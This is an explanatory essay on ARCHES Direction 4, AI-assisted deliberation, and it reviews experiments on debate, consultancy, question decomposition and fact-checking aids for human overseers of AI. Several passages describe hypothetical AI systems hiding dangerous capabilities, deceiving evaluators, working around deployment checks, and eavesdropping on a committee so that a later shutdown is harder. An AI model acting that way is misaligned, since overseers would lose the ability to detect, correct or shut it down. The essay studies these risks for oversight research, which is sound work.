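# AI-Assisted Deliberation as a Remedy for Failures of Human Comprehension in ARCHES

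## What ARCHES proposes and which failure it is meant to prevent

AI-assisted deliberation is the use of an AI system to help people think through information and reach decisions that they still endorse on reflection. Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, proposed it in June 2020 in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. The paper describes 29 directions for technical research that might reduce the risk of AI causing human extinction, and AI-assisted deliberation is Direction 4.

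Direction 4 in ARCHES responds to the worry that the people who must approve or supervise a powerful AI system may not understand it well enough to notice that it is dangerous. Direction 4 tries to help these people think better, whereas most technical approaches to the problem try to make the system easier to understand.

Critch and Krueger number their research directions but decline to rank them by importance. They also do not argue that extinction from AI is likely. They wrote for researchers who already took that possibility seriously and wanted to know what technical work might be relevant.

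### Delegation, and what Alice needs from Bob

ARCHES treats every relationship between people and AI systems as delegation, in which people who want something done hand responsibility for it to one or more systems. It uses this term so that its arguments do not depend on an AI system having a point of view of its own.

Critch and Krueger then sort cases by the number of human stakeholders and AI systems, listing the humans first. In single/single delegation, one human stakeholder hands a task to one AI system. Single/multi delegation has one stakeholder and several systems, multi/single has several stakeholders and one system, and multi/multi has several of both. An institution can count as a "single stakeholder" if it is organised well enough that an AI system could model it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave open when a real institution meets that condition.

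Direction 4 belongs to the single/single group, which ARCHES regards as a starting point that will not stay simple for long. Once a powerful system works well for one owner, outsiders will want some control over it, its creators may disagree about how to use it, and competitors will copy it.

ARCHES illustrates the single/single case with a chief executive, Alice, who delegates work to an employee, Bob. She needs some idea of how Bob works and what he can do, and she needs to explain her wishes in a way he will understand. Because Bob may misread her badly even if he means well, she also needs some means of stopping him, such as cancelling his building access or firing him. The corresponding human abilities with an AI system are comprehension (understanding how the system works and what it will do), instruction (conveying to it what it should do) and control (keeping or regaining command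 when the first two have failed). Critch and Krueger expect progress in comprehension to help with instruction and control, but not to replace work on either.

ARCHES points out that the analogy breaks down at comprehension. Alice can understand Bob partly by imagining herself in his place, and nobody can do that with an image classifier. ARCHES cites a 2017 experiment in which Su and colleagues trained a neural network that labelled 86% of the pictures in a standard collection correctly. Changing one pixel was enough to make the network mislabel about 68% of the pictures, and it assigned an average confidence of 73% to the wrong labels. In another experiment, Athalye and colleagues built a toy turtle that a widely used classifier labelled a rifle from almost every angle. Errors like these show a failure of human comprehension only because they surprise people, which means that people's own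 sense of what such a system can do also generalises badly.

### Prepotent AI and two ways of missing it

The danger in ARCHES is prepotent AI. An AI system is prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and no group of humans then alive could stop or reverse the transformation, even if every one of them agreed to. The transformation still counts as unstoppable if humans could alter its course but not halt or reverse it.

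This is a lower bar than superintelligence, which means an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field. Critch and Krueger suggest that a single strong capability might be enough, such as research and engineering beyond the combined efforts of the world's experts, self-replication too fast for anyone to intervene, or enough social skill to talk nations into giving up their resources. Similarly, a virus can kill an animal without being cleverer than it, as long as the virus gets past the immune system.

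ARCHES calls a prepotent system misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment. It argues that most prepotent systems would be misaligned unless someone worked hard to prevent it. Humans need a narrow range of temperature, air, water and food, while machines can already operate under the sea and on Mars. A large and unstoppable change to the planet, made without regard to those human needs, would probably leave at least one of them unmet.

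Critch and Krueger classify the ways a society could come to deploy such a thing by asking a series of questions about the developers. Each answer corresponds to a type of risk.

| Risk type | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| 1a, uncoordinated development | No single team was responsible; the system arose from the work of several |
| 1b, unrecognised prepotence | One team built the system and did not realise that it was or would become prepotent |
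| 1c, unrecognised misalignment | The team recognised the prepotence and missed the misalignment |
| 1d, involuntary deployment | The team saw the danger, and deployment happened against its wishes |
| 1e, voluntary deployment | The team permitted the deployment |

Direction 4 is meant to address Types 1b and 1c. In both, well-meaning developers hold a false belief about their own system and presumably would not have deployed it had they known the truth. Better understanding would help much less if someone stole the system, or if the group deploying it did not care whether humanity survived.

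Unrecognised prepotence can arise before or after release. A team may deploy a system that is already prepotent because the team never checked, or checked badly. Or the system may be harmless at release and become prepotent later, while its developers lack the information to notice, ignore the information they have, or fail to draw the right conclusion from it. A deliberation tool best suits the last case, where the developers have the information they need but reason badly from it.

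Type 1b also tends to lead to misalignment, because developers who misjudge how much a system can do will have planned their safety work on false assumptions.

Both mistakes are harder to avoid if the system's behaviour hides the relevant facts. Critch and Krueger describe two ways this could happen. A selection process that discards systems with visibly dangerous capabilities may favour systems whose dangerous capabilities are hard to see. Or a system that can plan and reason about people may learn to work around measures meant to prevent its deployment. They add that we can call such behaviour deception without deciding whether the system intends anything.

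### The text of Direction 4

ARCHES spends about two pages on AI-assisted deliberation, which Critch and Krueger define as the capability of a computer system to help humans reflect on information and arrive at decisions that they "reflectively endorse". The system might offer arguments or observations too complex for a person to find alone, or even arguments that the person could not fully reason through after being shown them. The latter is ambitious, since the person then relies on the assistant for part of the reasoning as well as for the discovery. The definition does not specify whether the assistant may be the same system that the person is trying to judge.

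ARCHES presents AI-assisted deliberation as a complement to Direction 1, transparency and explainability, which covers methods for inspecting the inside of an AI system or explaining what its decisions depend on. Transparency puts information into a form that a person can take in, and deliberation tools help the person direct their own thoughts while analysing it. For example, if a system recommends a change to how a power grid is run, a transparency tool might show which measurements most influenced the recommendation. A deliberation tool would then help the operator work out whether those measurements ought to have mattered, what else could explain them, and what to test before agreeing.

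Critch and Krueger compare AI-assisted deliberation to the help a busy executive gets from employees and expert advisers, who make important choices easier to evaluate. Depending on these advisers also lets them manipulate the executive, accidentally or deliberately.

ARCHES argues that AI-assisted deliberation might be unnecessary if humanity insisted that every powerful AI system obey fairly simple constraints, because people would then be unlikely to misunderstand its reasoning or activities. Without such constraints, people will struggle to follow the discoveries and actions of systems designed to exceed human creativity. Overseers with better guidance from AI-assisted deliberation are less likely to overlook prepotence or misalignment, so there should be fewer Type 1b and 1c deployments.

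That chain is plausible, but it assumes that the overseers have the authority to act on what they notice and that the danger leaves some trace in the information available to them. Careful thinking about test results cannot reveal a capability that the tests never brought out. Where a system's behaviour conceals what it can do, deliberation depends on transparency methods and good tests to supply the evidence.

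Critch and Krueger also expect the direction to help other safety methods that rely on human feedback, and name three. Direction 6, preference learning, infers what people want from what they say and do. Direction 17, hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning, concerns supervising AI systems when human feedback is scarce. Direction 23, moderating human belief disagreements, belongs to the multi/single group. Because the quality of feedback depends on people's judgement, a tool that improved judgement would in principle improve all three. Critch and Krueger also suggest that better models of how people think, the subject of Direction 8, might contribute to work on deliberation.

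ARCHES does not connect Direction 4 with every risk to which a reader might apply it. It says that avoiding Type 1a would take "well-deliberated and respected assessments" of what publicly available algorithms could do in combination, which sounds like work for a deliberation tool. Type 2d is a social condition in which people fail to assess the risks of AI collectively because discussion of the subject has become alarmist, politicised or secretive. The text of Direction 4 mentions neither type, so applying it to them is the reader's extension, though a reasonable one.

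### The evidence in 2020

Critch and Krueger suggested building on two pieces of existing work. One was a pair of trials, published in 2014 and 2017, of automated programs that delivered cognitive behavioural therapy over the internet. They report that the programs were somewhat effective at reducing some symptoms of psychological distress, compared with reading an e-book in one trial and waiting for a human therapist in the other. They hypothesised from this that automated agents might also help people with stressful or difficult decisions.

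Overseeing a powerful AI system is very different from what the trials tested. They measured how people felt, and a person can feel better about a decision without deciding any better. They also used weak comparisons, a book or a waiting list, neither of which can respond to the patient. And patients can judge their own distress fairly well, whereas the overseer in ARCHES needs help because they cannot tell unaided whether the system is safe.

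The other piece was HCH, a scheme by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano for breaking a hard question into smaller ones. The research group Ought had begun to test it. HCH is much closer to the purpose, but Critch and Krueger report no results from it. Their section contains no algorithm, no experiment of their own and no measure of whether a deliberation tool had worked.

A few months later, in November 2020, Critch published a table that scored ten fields of AI research on how much they might help with existential safety. Deliberation was not one of the ten. Interpretability and accountability in machine learning scored highest, at 8 out of 10. Preference learning, the established field that corresponds to Direction 6, tied for lowest with robustness to unfamiliar conditions, at 1 out of 10.

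Critch restricted the table to established fields, in which researchers were already working and publishing, and not directions in which he wanted those fields to move. The omission of AI-assisted deliberation is therefore not a poor mark, and at most suggests that he did not count it as a separate field in 2020. He also called the scores "entirely subjective". The low mark for preference learning is more awkward for Direction 4, because part of the case for Direction 4 is that it supports that kind of work.

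### The failure in 2026

Critch and Krueger wrote that deployments of present-day AI did not pose existential risks, because the systems were too limited in capability and scope. This claim covers only the systems of June 2020. By 2026, a leading developer was arguing at length about whether its own models posed such risks.

The AI company Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a chapter on whether its models might be misaligned in ways that lead to catastrophe. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the full report is 186 pages long, and the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The chapter relies on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Anthropic also lists ways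 it could be wrong. The models' covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes, and awareness of being evaluated might be more common in them.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the chapter in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on the training meant to align the models. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal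 version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing.

Nobody in this exchange suggests that the models were prepotent, so it is not a Type 1c event. It resembles one in the position of the people making the judgement. Their verdict was reassuring mostly because they thought the models could not yet do enough harm, and that reason weakens with each more capable model.

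Judging capability was not straightforward either. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This resembles the Type 1b mistake on a smaller scale, with the warning threshold in place of prepotence.

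The misalignment chapter also has a section of about two pages titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". An AI system had thus begun to take part in reviewing an argument about AI risk. Claude is a family of models from Anthropic, which also developed the systems under assessment.

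## Helping one person judge an AI system

In the single/single case, an assistant helps one overseer decide whether to accept an AI system's output. To test whether the help works, a researcher first records the overseer's own judgement and their confidence in it. The overseer then gets the help and judges again. The researcher compares this second judgement with the overseer's unaided judgement, the AI's own judgement, and the result the overseer would have got by always deferring to the AI.

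The first judgement can also be useful to the assistant. Critch and Krueger point out that an assistant may need to model what a person believes to decide when and how to help, and the easiest way to learn what someone believes is to ask them. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, built an assistant on this principle. Participants predicted an applicant's chance of getting into graduate school and gave their opinion on each aspect of the application. The assistant compared these opinions with its own estimates and started a discussion of the differences. Either side could then revise its prediction. People predicted more accurately with this assistant than with a conventional one that explained its recommendation, and they were better at telling when to rely on it. However, the study was exploratory, and Ma and colleagues deliberately chose applicants on whom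 people and the AI tended to disagree, so the benefit may be smaller where they mostly agree.

### Why overall accuracy is the wrong measure

In an invented example, an AI system produces 100 outputs, 75 good and 25 wrong. Working alone, an overseer accepts 71 of the good outputs and catches 5 of the wrong ones. With an assistant, the same overseer accepts 66 of the good outputs and catches 10 of the wrong ones.

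| Overseer | Good outputs accepted (of 75) | Wrong outputs caught (of 25) | Correct judgements | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defers to the AI every time | 75 | 0 | 75 | 0.43 |
| Unaided | 71 | 5 | 76 | 0.57 |
| Aided | 66 | 10 | 76 | 0.65 |

The overseer's overall accuracy is 76 with or without the assistant, so by that measure the assistant looks useless, even though it doubled the number of errors caught. Someone who approved everything without looking would have nearly the same accuracy.

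The last column gives macro-F1, which does separate them. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the two classes of output, good and wrong, so the 25 wrong outputs count for as much as the 75 good ones. The F1 score for a class is 2*T* / (2*T* + *P* + *N*), where *T* is the number of outputs the overseer correctly puts in the class, *P* is the number they put there by mistake, and *N* is the number they leave out by mistake. For the aided overseer and the wrong outputs, that is 20 / (20 + 9 + 15), or about 0.45. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports macro-F1 because accuracy would reward a judge who gives the same verdict every time.

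With the assistant, the overseer also rejects nine good outputs instead of four. That might be too many false alarms for a tool that drafts emails. But in the cases ARCHES addresses, a false alarm causes delay, while a missed error could do irreversible harm, so catching errors matters much more than avoiding false alarms.

### Splitting a question into smaller ones

ARCHES cites HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a scheme by Paul Christiano. In HCH, a person has an imaginary machine that answers any question exactly as that person would if they had the machine too. The person can split a hard question and pass the parts to what are in effect copies of themselves, who can split their parts further. Christiano hoped the final answer would reflect the person's own judgement, backed by far more thought than one person could manage. Nobody can build a perfect imitation, so a practical version would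 have to use an AI model's prediction of what the person would say.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* gives an example of an AI model splitting up the question of whether the cartoon dog Scooby Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The model asks what kind of animal Scooby Doo is (a Great Dane), how big a Great Dane is (32 to 36 inches tall for an adult male) and how big a kangaroo's pouch is (about 12 inches deep and 8 inches wide). Given those answers, the dog clearly would not fit. Under HCH, the copy given the question about Great Danes could split it again, into height and weight. An overseer who doubts the conclusion can check each answer separately.

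Ought (2020) tested whether people could check arguments in this piecemeal way. In each trial, an expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine it. Other participants rated single steps of the argument without seeing the rest. A claim passed only if the combined ratings for every step were high enough.

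There were 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When they judged arguments with two levels of support, the procedure accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. But Ought chose its rule for combining the ratings after seeing the data, and another rule it tried gave 55%. Participants disagreed widely about the same steps, and on average they leaned towards believing claims, including false ones.

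Ought also looked at why false claims got through. Nine passed under a more lenient rule, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. Missing context was also a problem. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and it was supported by quotations in which the characters were called "kids" and "brats". It was clear from elsewhere in the review that they were older (one was a college graduate), but no short quotation could show this. Splitting an argument makes each step easier to check, but it can also remove the context needed to spot a mistake.

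### Showing arguments for both answers

A simpler form of help is to have the AI argue for each possible answer before the overseer decides. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried this in the first of two studies in *Confirmation bias*. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person gave a first answer with a probability, questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked, and answered again. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

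People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, still significantly worse than the model's own 75%. Those who saw both arguments scored 73% and those who did not scored 69%, and Recchia and colleagues found no significant benefit from the arguments overall. But on the questions the model had got wrong, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate than those who had not, with no comparable loss of accuracy on the questions it had got right. Overall accuracy tends to hide this pattern. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the finding needs repeating.

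The arguments seem to have worked by making people defer less to the model. After the conversation, people who had read them typically multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about three, compared with about five for people who had not.

Even so, people usually failed to overrule the model when it was wrong. Each of the 192 people faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly, fewer than the 96 expected from guessing. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed that the model had contradicted itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

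Their second study gave people internet access and more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For every question, they saw an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 and knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of points to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

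The list did not help. People who had it scored 73% and people without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 75%. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Online research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although less so than when it was right.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the same work, quotes participants explaining why they came to trust wrong answers. One had found no information "which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. Finding no contradiction is very weak evidence after 20 minutes on an unfamiliar point of surgery or evidence law, though the same conclusion would be reasonable for someone who knew the subject and had searched thoroughly.

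Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, so some people could do much better than the AI on these questions. Because the group was too small and not randomly chosen, these results cannot show that the AI's answers held people back.

### Debate and consultancy

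In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Advocates of debate hope a false position will be harder to defend when an opponent is looking for flaws in it. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single AI system that argues for one answer.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate and consultancy on claims about COVID-19, a topic on which people already hold strong opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. Each judge read a claim, marked it true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After three rounds of debate or consultancy, in which the judge could ask questions and the AI systems could cite sources, the judge decided again. The consultant argued for an assigned answer that was right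 half the time.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly under consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Nearly all the harm from consultancy fell on judges with mainstream views, whose accuracy dropped from 63.4% to about 56%. Sceptical judges improved under both procedures, and debate's advantage over consultancy was not statistically significant for them.

The damage came from consultants talking judges out of right answers. In 140 consultancy sessions, the judge's first judgement was right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer. The consultant changed the judge's mind in about half of these sessions. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of all consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates.

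Rahman and colleagues then replaced the human judges with GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that was also debating. Without further instructions, it scored 69.8% after a debate, about the same as people. It scored 78.5% when they gave it personas based on the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19 and let the debaters see those personas.

Personas made GPT-4o a more accurate judge but did not make it judge more like the people it was imitating. After debates, the judges with personas agreed with their human counterparts 66.1% of the time, and the judges without personas did so 67.9% of the time. The gain in accuracy therefore does not show that an AI imitation of the overseer could do the overseer's job. If an AI judge made the decision, someone would also still have to decide whether to trust that judge, which is the problem Direction 4 is meant to solve.

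Elasky and colleagues tested when debate helps, using only AI judges. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic model agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, a judge heard only from the proposer, which could argue for its own answer. Adding the critic raised macro-F1 by between 7 and 16 percentage points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the share of wrong solutions the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed about the same.

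In the successful pairs, but not the others, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the unsuccessful pairs, the judge did much less checking once a critic was involved and treated the critic's opinion as evidence. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one good critique gave most of the benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds for human judges.

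### An assistant that checks facts

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Google DeepMind researchers Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied a more ordinary assistant that searches the web to check a factual claim. By itself, the assistant correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, compared with 75.1% for a typical person working alone.

That leaves little for people to add overall, so the researchers looked for sentences on which people were more accurate. On the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

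The researchers then tested whether the assistant could help people with these hard cases, even though it was worse at them than the people were. They ran ten versions of the task, each with a separate group of about 72 people. One version offered no help, and the other nine showed different parts of the assistant's work.

The only help that significantly improved accuracy was showing people the assistant's search results and the passages it had selected as evidence, but not its reasoning or verdict. People given this help scored 73.3%, against 69.3% with no help. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, people who saw the evidence did no worse than people without help.

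When the assistant's verdict was right, people were most accurate (86%) if they saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict together. But seeing all three made people significantly less accurate than they would have been alone when the verdict was wrong. People also relied too much on a verdict shown with only a confidence score. A short debate, with one full case for each answer, neither helped nor hurt, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people may have ignored it.

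When several people rated each hard sentence with the evidence in front of them, accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3%, better than either people or the assistant alone. By a later round, the same pool of people had become more skilled, raising their unaided accuracy from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence then no longer improved their judgements of the hard sentences, and the version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores made those judgements worse. Anyone using such a tool would need to keep testing it as the overseers gain experience.

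### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments compared their help with different baselines. The consultant in the COVID-19 study was wrong half the time by design, so a judge who always deferred to it would have scored about 50%. A judge who always deferred to GPT-4 in Recchia and colleagues' second study would have scored 75%, a much harder score to beat. The second study is also closer to real oversight, where the system is usually right and argues for its own answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which people judging a leading AI model did better with a special procedure than when they heard the model argue for its own answer. Elasky and colleagues found such an advantage, but with AI judges. As models improve, judges who always defer to them will score higher still, and the few remaining errors will probably be harder to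 find.

Results also depend on whether the person has knowledge the AI lacks. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people who talked to the chatbot less were more often right. They suggest that many people answered when they knew the answer and deferred when they did not. This involves no real scrutiny of the model, and it raises scores only while people have relevant knowledge that the model lacks. Jain and colleagues got their gains by sending people only the sentences on which people still outperformed the AI.

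The form of the help explains some of the rest, because an overseer can check whether a quoted passage supports a claim but can only trust or distrust a verdict. Elasky and colleagues' first condition may also explain why debate failed in the fact-checking study. On those hard sentences, the assistant was less accurate than the people it was helping, so it had little to offer as a critic.

For someone building a tool today, this evidence favours showing sources before verdicts and using a critic only if it has been shown to spot errors better than the overseer does. Arguments for both answers are easy to produce and may help when the system is wrong, but the evidence for this benefit comes from one exploratory analysis.

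### From known answers to misalignment

The researchers in these experiments knew which film claims were false, which legal answers were wrong and which sentences were inaccurate, so they could count the errors that people caught. Nobody has an answer key for whether a powerful AI system is misaligned. An overseer may have only one system to judge and one decision to make, with no way to learn how often their judgements of this kind are right.

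The available evidence also differs. A fact-checking assistant can find a reliable web page about most factual claims, but an overseer can't look up whether a new model would behave well after deployment. The overseer has to rely on tests and transparency methods. A misaligned system might influence their results, and the assistant might also be misleading. Elasky and colleagues chose programming problems and puzzles because a computer could check the answers, and they describe any benefit in areas where answers are harder to check as a hypothesis.

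Recchia and colleagues also warn that people evaluating a powerful system, who usually know how capable it is, may go from believing that it is competent to believing that it is aligned. Evaluators can also guess how the system would answer if asked whether it was safe. They may therefore lean towards that answer before any assistant has helped them, much as participants leaned towards GPT-4's.

The case for a system's safety also tends to depend on what nobody has found, such as signs of hidden capabilities or of bad behaviour outside tests. People handled this kind of evidence badly even on easy material. Ought's judges overlooked missing support in arguments about film reviews, and some of Recchia and colleagues' participants took finding no contradiction in a short search as proof that the AI was right. An overseer who approves a system because a review found no sign of misalignment could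 be making the same mistake, unless they know how likely the review was to find such a sign if there was one.

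## Helping a committee reach a shared judgement

Boards and committees supervise many important systems, so an assistant will often have several overseers to help. Critch and Krueger call this multi/single delegation and expect it to add little to the problem of comprehension, because a tool that helps one person understand an AI system can easily help many people understand the same system. The only remaining problem they describe is privacy for operating committees (Direction 21). A committee must be able to discuss the system without the system learning what its members say.

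Committee members may also disagree about what they have learned. In Direction 23, moderating human belief disagreements, Critch and Krueger propose a service to help them and suggest building it partly with techniques from Direction 4. They classify it under instruction rather than comprehension, presumably because a divided committee cannot tell a system what to do.

ARCHES claims that tools for understanding a system scale easily. But a group whose members all understand the system can still judge it badly, for instance if they talk each other out of a correct suspicion.

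### Discussing a system that may be listening

In the scenario for Direction 21, a committee member begins to suspect that a socially intelligent AI system is misaligned and should be shut down. If the member proposes a shutdown and the others reject it, the system could find out and take steps to make a later shutdown harder. The member may therefore decide not to warn the committee.

Secure rooms and computers are the first defence against eavesdropping. When the potential eavesdropper is an AI system, its designers can also shape how it behaves, an option that people guarding against a human spy lack. Critch and Krueger suggest using transparency tools to detect when a system is working out private information from public information. Its developers could then return it to an earlier state and repair it.

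ARCHES also suggests constraining the system so that its behaviour would not depend on the committee's private discussions even if it saw them. Research on fairness in machine learning already offers methods for keeping a decision from depending on a protected characteristic, and here the discussions would be treated as that characteristic. The system could respond to the committee's final instructions but not to the arguments that led to them.

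The drawback is that a system that ignores leaked information gives no sign of the leak, so the committee might wrongly conclude that its meetings were secure. If an attacker or a malfunction later removed the constraint, the system could act on the private discussions it had stored. Critch and Krueger therefore want this safeguard in addition to ordinary security.

Critch and Krueger acknowledge that Direction 22, modelling human committee deliberation, is "directly contrary" to Direction 21. A system that serves a committee may need to predict what its members would decide in a much longer meeting, so that it can fill in details they left out. It may also need to predict how much risk they would accept, or what would happen if one member considered leaving to build a competing system. Critch and Krueger propose fitting a model of several interacting agents to the committee's observed behaviour,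 but leave open how to pursue both directions. A committee could let the system study only its routine decisions, but a good model of those might be enough to predict how the members would vote on a shutdown.

Critch and Krueger do not discuss the committee's privacy, but their scenario implies a problem, because an AI assistant has to read or hear a discussion to help with it. If the assistant is another copy of the system under review, that system has access to the committee's discussion of it. A different model is safer, but its developer may keep the transcripts, and a later version of the system under review might be trained on them. The concern is realistic, since Anthropic has already had Claude review a risk assessment of its own models. A committee could reduce the risk by running another developer's assistant on isolated machines and by discussing any shutdown without it.

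### What agreement is worth

Direction 23 is meant for disagreements about facts. Critch and Krueger imagine two rival developers who each believe their own approach is safer and more likely to succeed. If a trusted service helped them agree on who would win a race, they might join forces and give the likely winner slightly more influence. The service might also detect that an overseer has a conflict of interest and suggest that the overseer reconsider or withdraw from the decision.

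Critch and Krueger take encouragement from a theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976. It concerns two people who start with the same probabilities for everything (a common prior), see different evidence and update perfectly by Bayes' rule. Their estimates of a probability must be equal if those estimates are common knowledge, meaning that both people know both estimates, both know that they both know them, and so on without end. Each person can treat the other's estimate as a sign of what the other has seen, even without knowing what the evidence was.

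The theorem sets no limit on how long two people would have to talk. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Scott Aaronson studied a conversation in which they take turns announcing their current estimates, each updating on what the other has said. He proved that they need at most 1/(*δε*²) announcements before their estimates are within *ε* of each other with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

The proof tracks the average square of an estimate over all the situations the two people might be in. This average cannot exceed 1, because the estimates lie between 0 and 1. As long as the two people's estimates differ by more than *ε* with probability at least *δ*, each announcement raises the average by more than *δε*², so there can be at most 1/(*δε*²) such announcements.

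Critch and Krueger say that agreement takes 1/*ε*² bits, which would be only 100 bits for agreement to within 0.1. That figure leaves out *δ* and a constant. If the two people also want a 90% chance of agreeing that closely, the bound is 1,000 announcements, each of which is a number that may have infinitely many digits. Aaronson also analysed a version with two-bit messages, in which each person says only whether their estimate is higher than, lower than or close to that of an onlooker who has heard the whole conversation. His proof gives a bound of about three million of these messages in the same case, though he did not try to reduce the constant. Importantly, the bound does not grow with the amount of evidence each person has. For a committee in which everyone hears everyone else, it grows in proportion to the number of members.

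In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice thinks there is a 90% chance. If both met the theorem's conditions, Alice should expect Bob's estimate to move, on average, to 90% once he hears hers, which is not how real conversations go.

Both people must also be honest and know what evidence the other might have seen. Aaronson's method for people with limited computing power also takes a number of steps that he calls impractical. But he thinks the weakest assumption is the common prior. People's upbringing and temperament shape their starting beliefs, and overseers from rival companies or governments may start with very different views of how dangerous AI is likely to be.

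Later work relaxes some of these conditions. Critch and Krueger cite a 2013 result by Ziv Hellman showing that the size of the difference between two people's priors limits how far they can disagree. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) gives a similar limit for people whose estimates are only approximately common knowledge. If members still disagree after exchanging estimates many times, a moderating service could use these results to diagnose why. It should look for different starting beliefs, dishonesty or a failure to update, and not just supply more evidence.

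Committee members can agree perfectly and still be no closer to the right answer. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives an example that is easy to adapt to a committee. Suppose two overseers each hold the result of a different test, and each result is equally likely to be positive or negative. The system is dangerous if exactly one result is positive. Each overseer, knowing only one result, puts the chance of danger at 50%. They agree immediately, and could exchange estimates forever without learning anything. If they shared their test results instead, they would know whether the system is dangerous.

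Frongillo and colleagues proved that agreement between two people brings accuracy when their information has diminishing returns, meaning that each person's information is less useful to someone who already has the other's. Accuracy here means being close to what the two would believe if they pooled everything they knew, so they can still be wrong about the world if their combined evidence is misleading.

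They also point out that, under the usual measure of agreement, two people nearly agree even if one puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten billion and the other at one in a hundred. An overseer deciding whether to deploy a system may find the first risk negligible and the second intolerable. Their results also hold for measures that count these two estimates as a large disagreement.

Critch and Krueger warn that a service that pushes for agreement at the expense of truth could lead institutions into groupthink, where members bend their beliefs to fit the consensus. The same knowledge of how beliefs change could also help someone manipulate the members.

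### An AI mediator that finds common ground

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning statements. The members rank these, write criticisms of the group's favourite, and receive revised statements chosen in the same way.

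Across the experiments, which had 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only shared their opinions. The AI's first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave the minority somewhat more.

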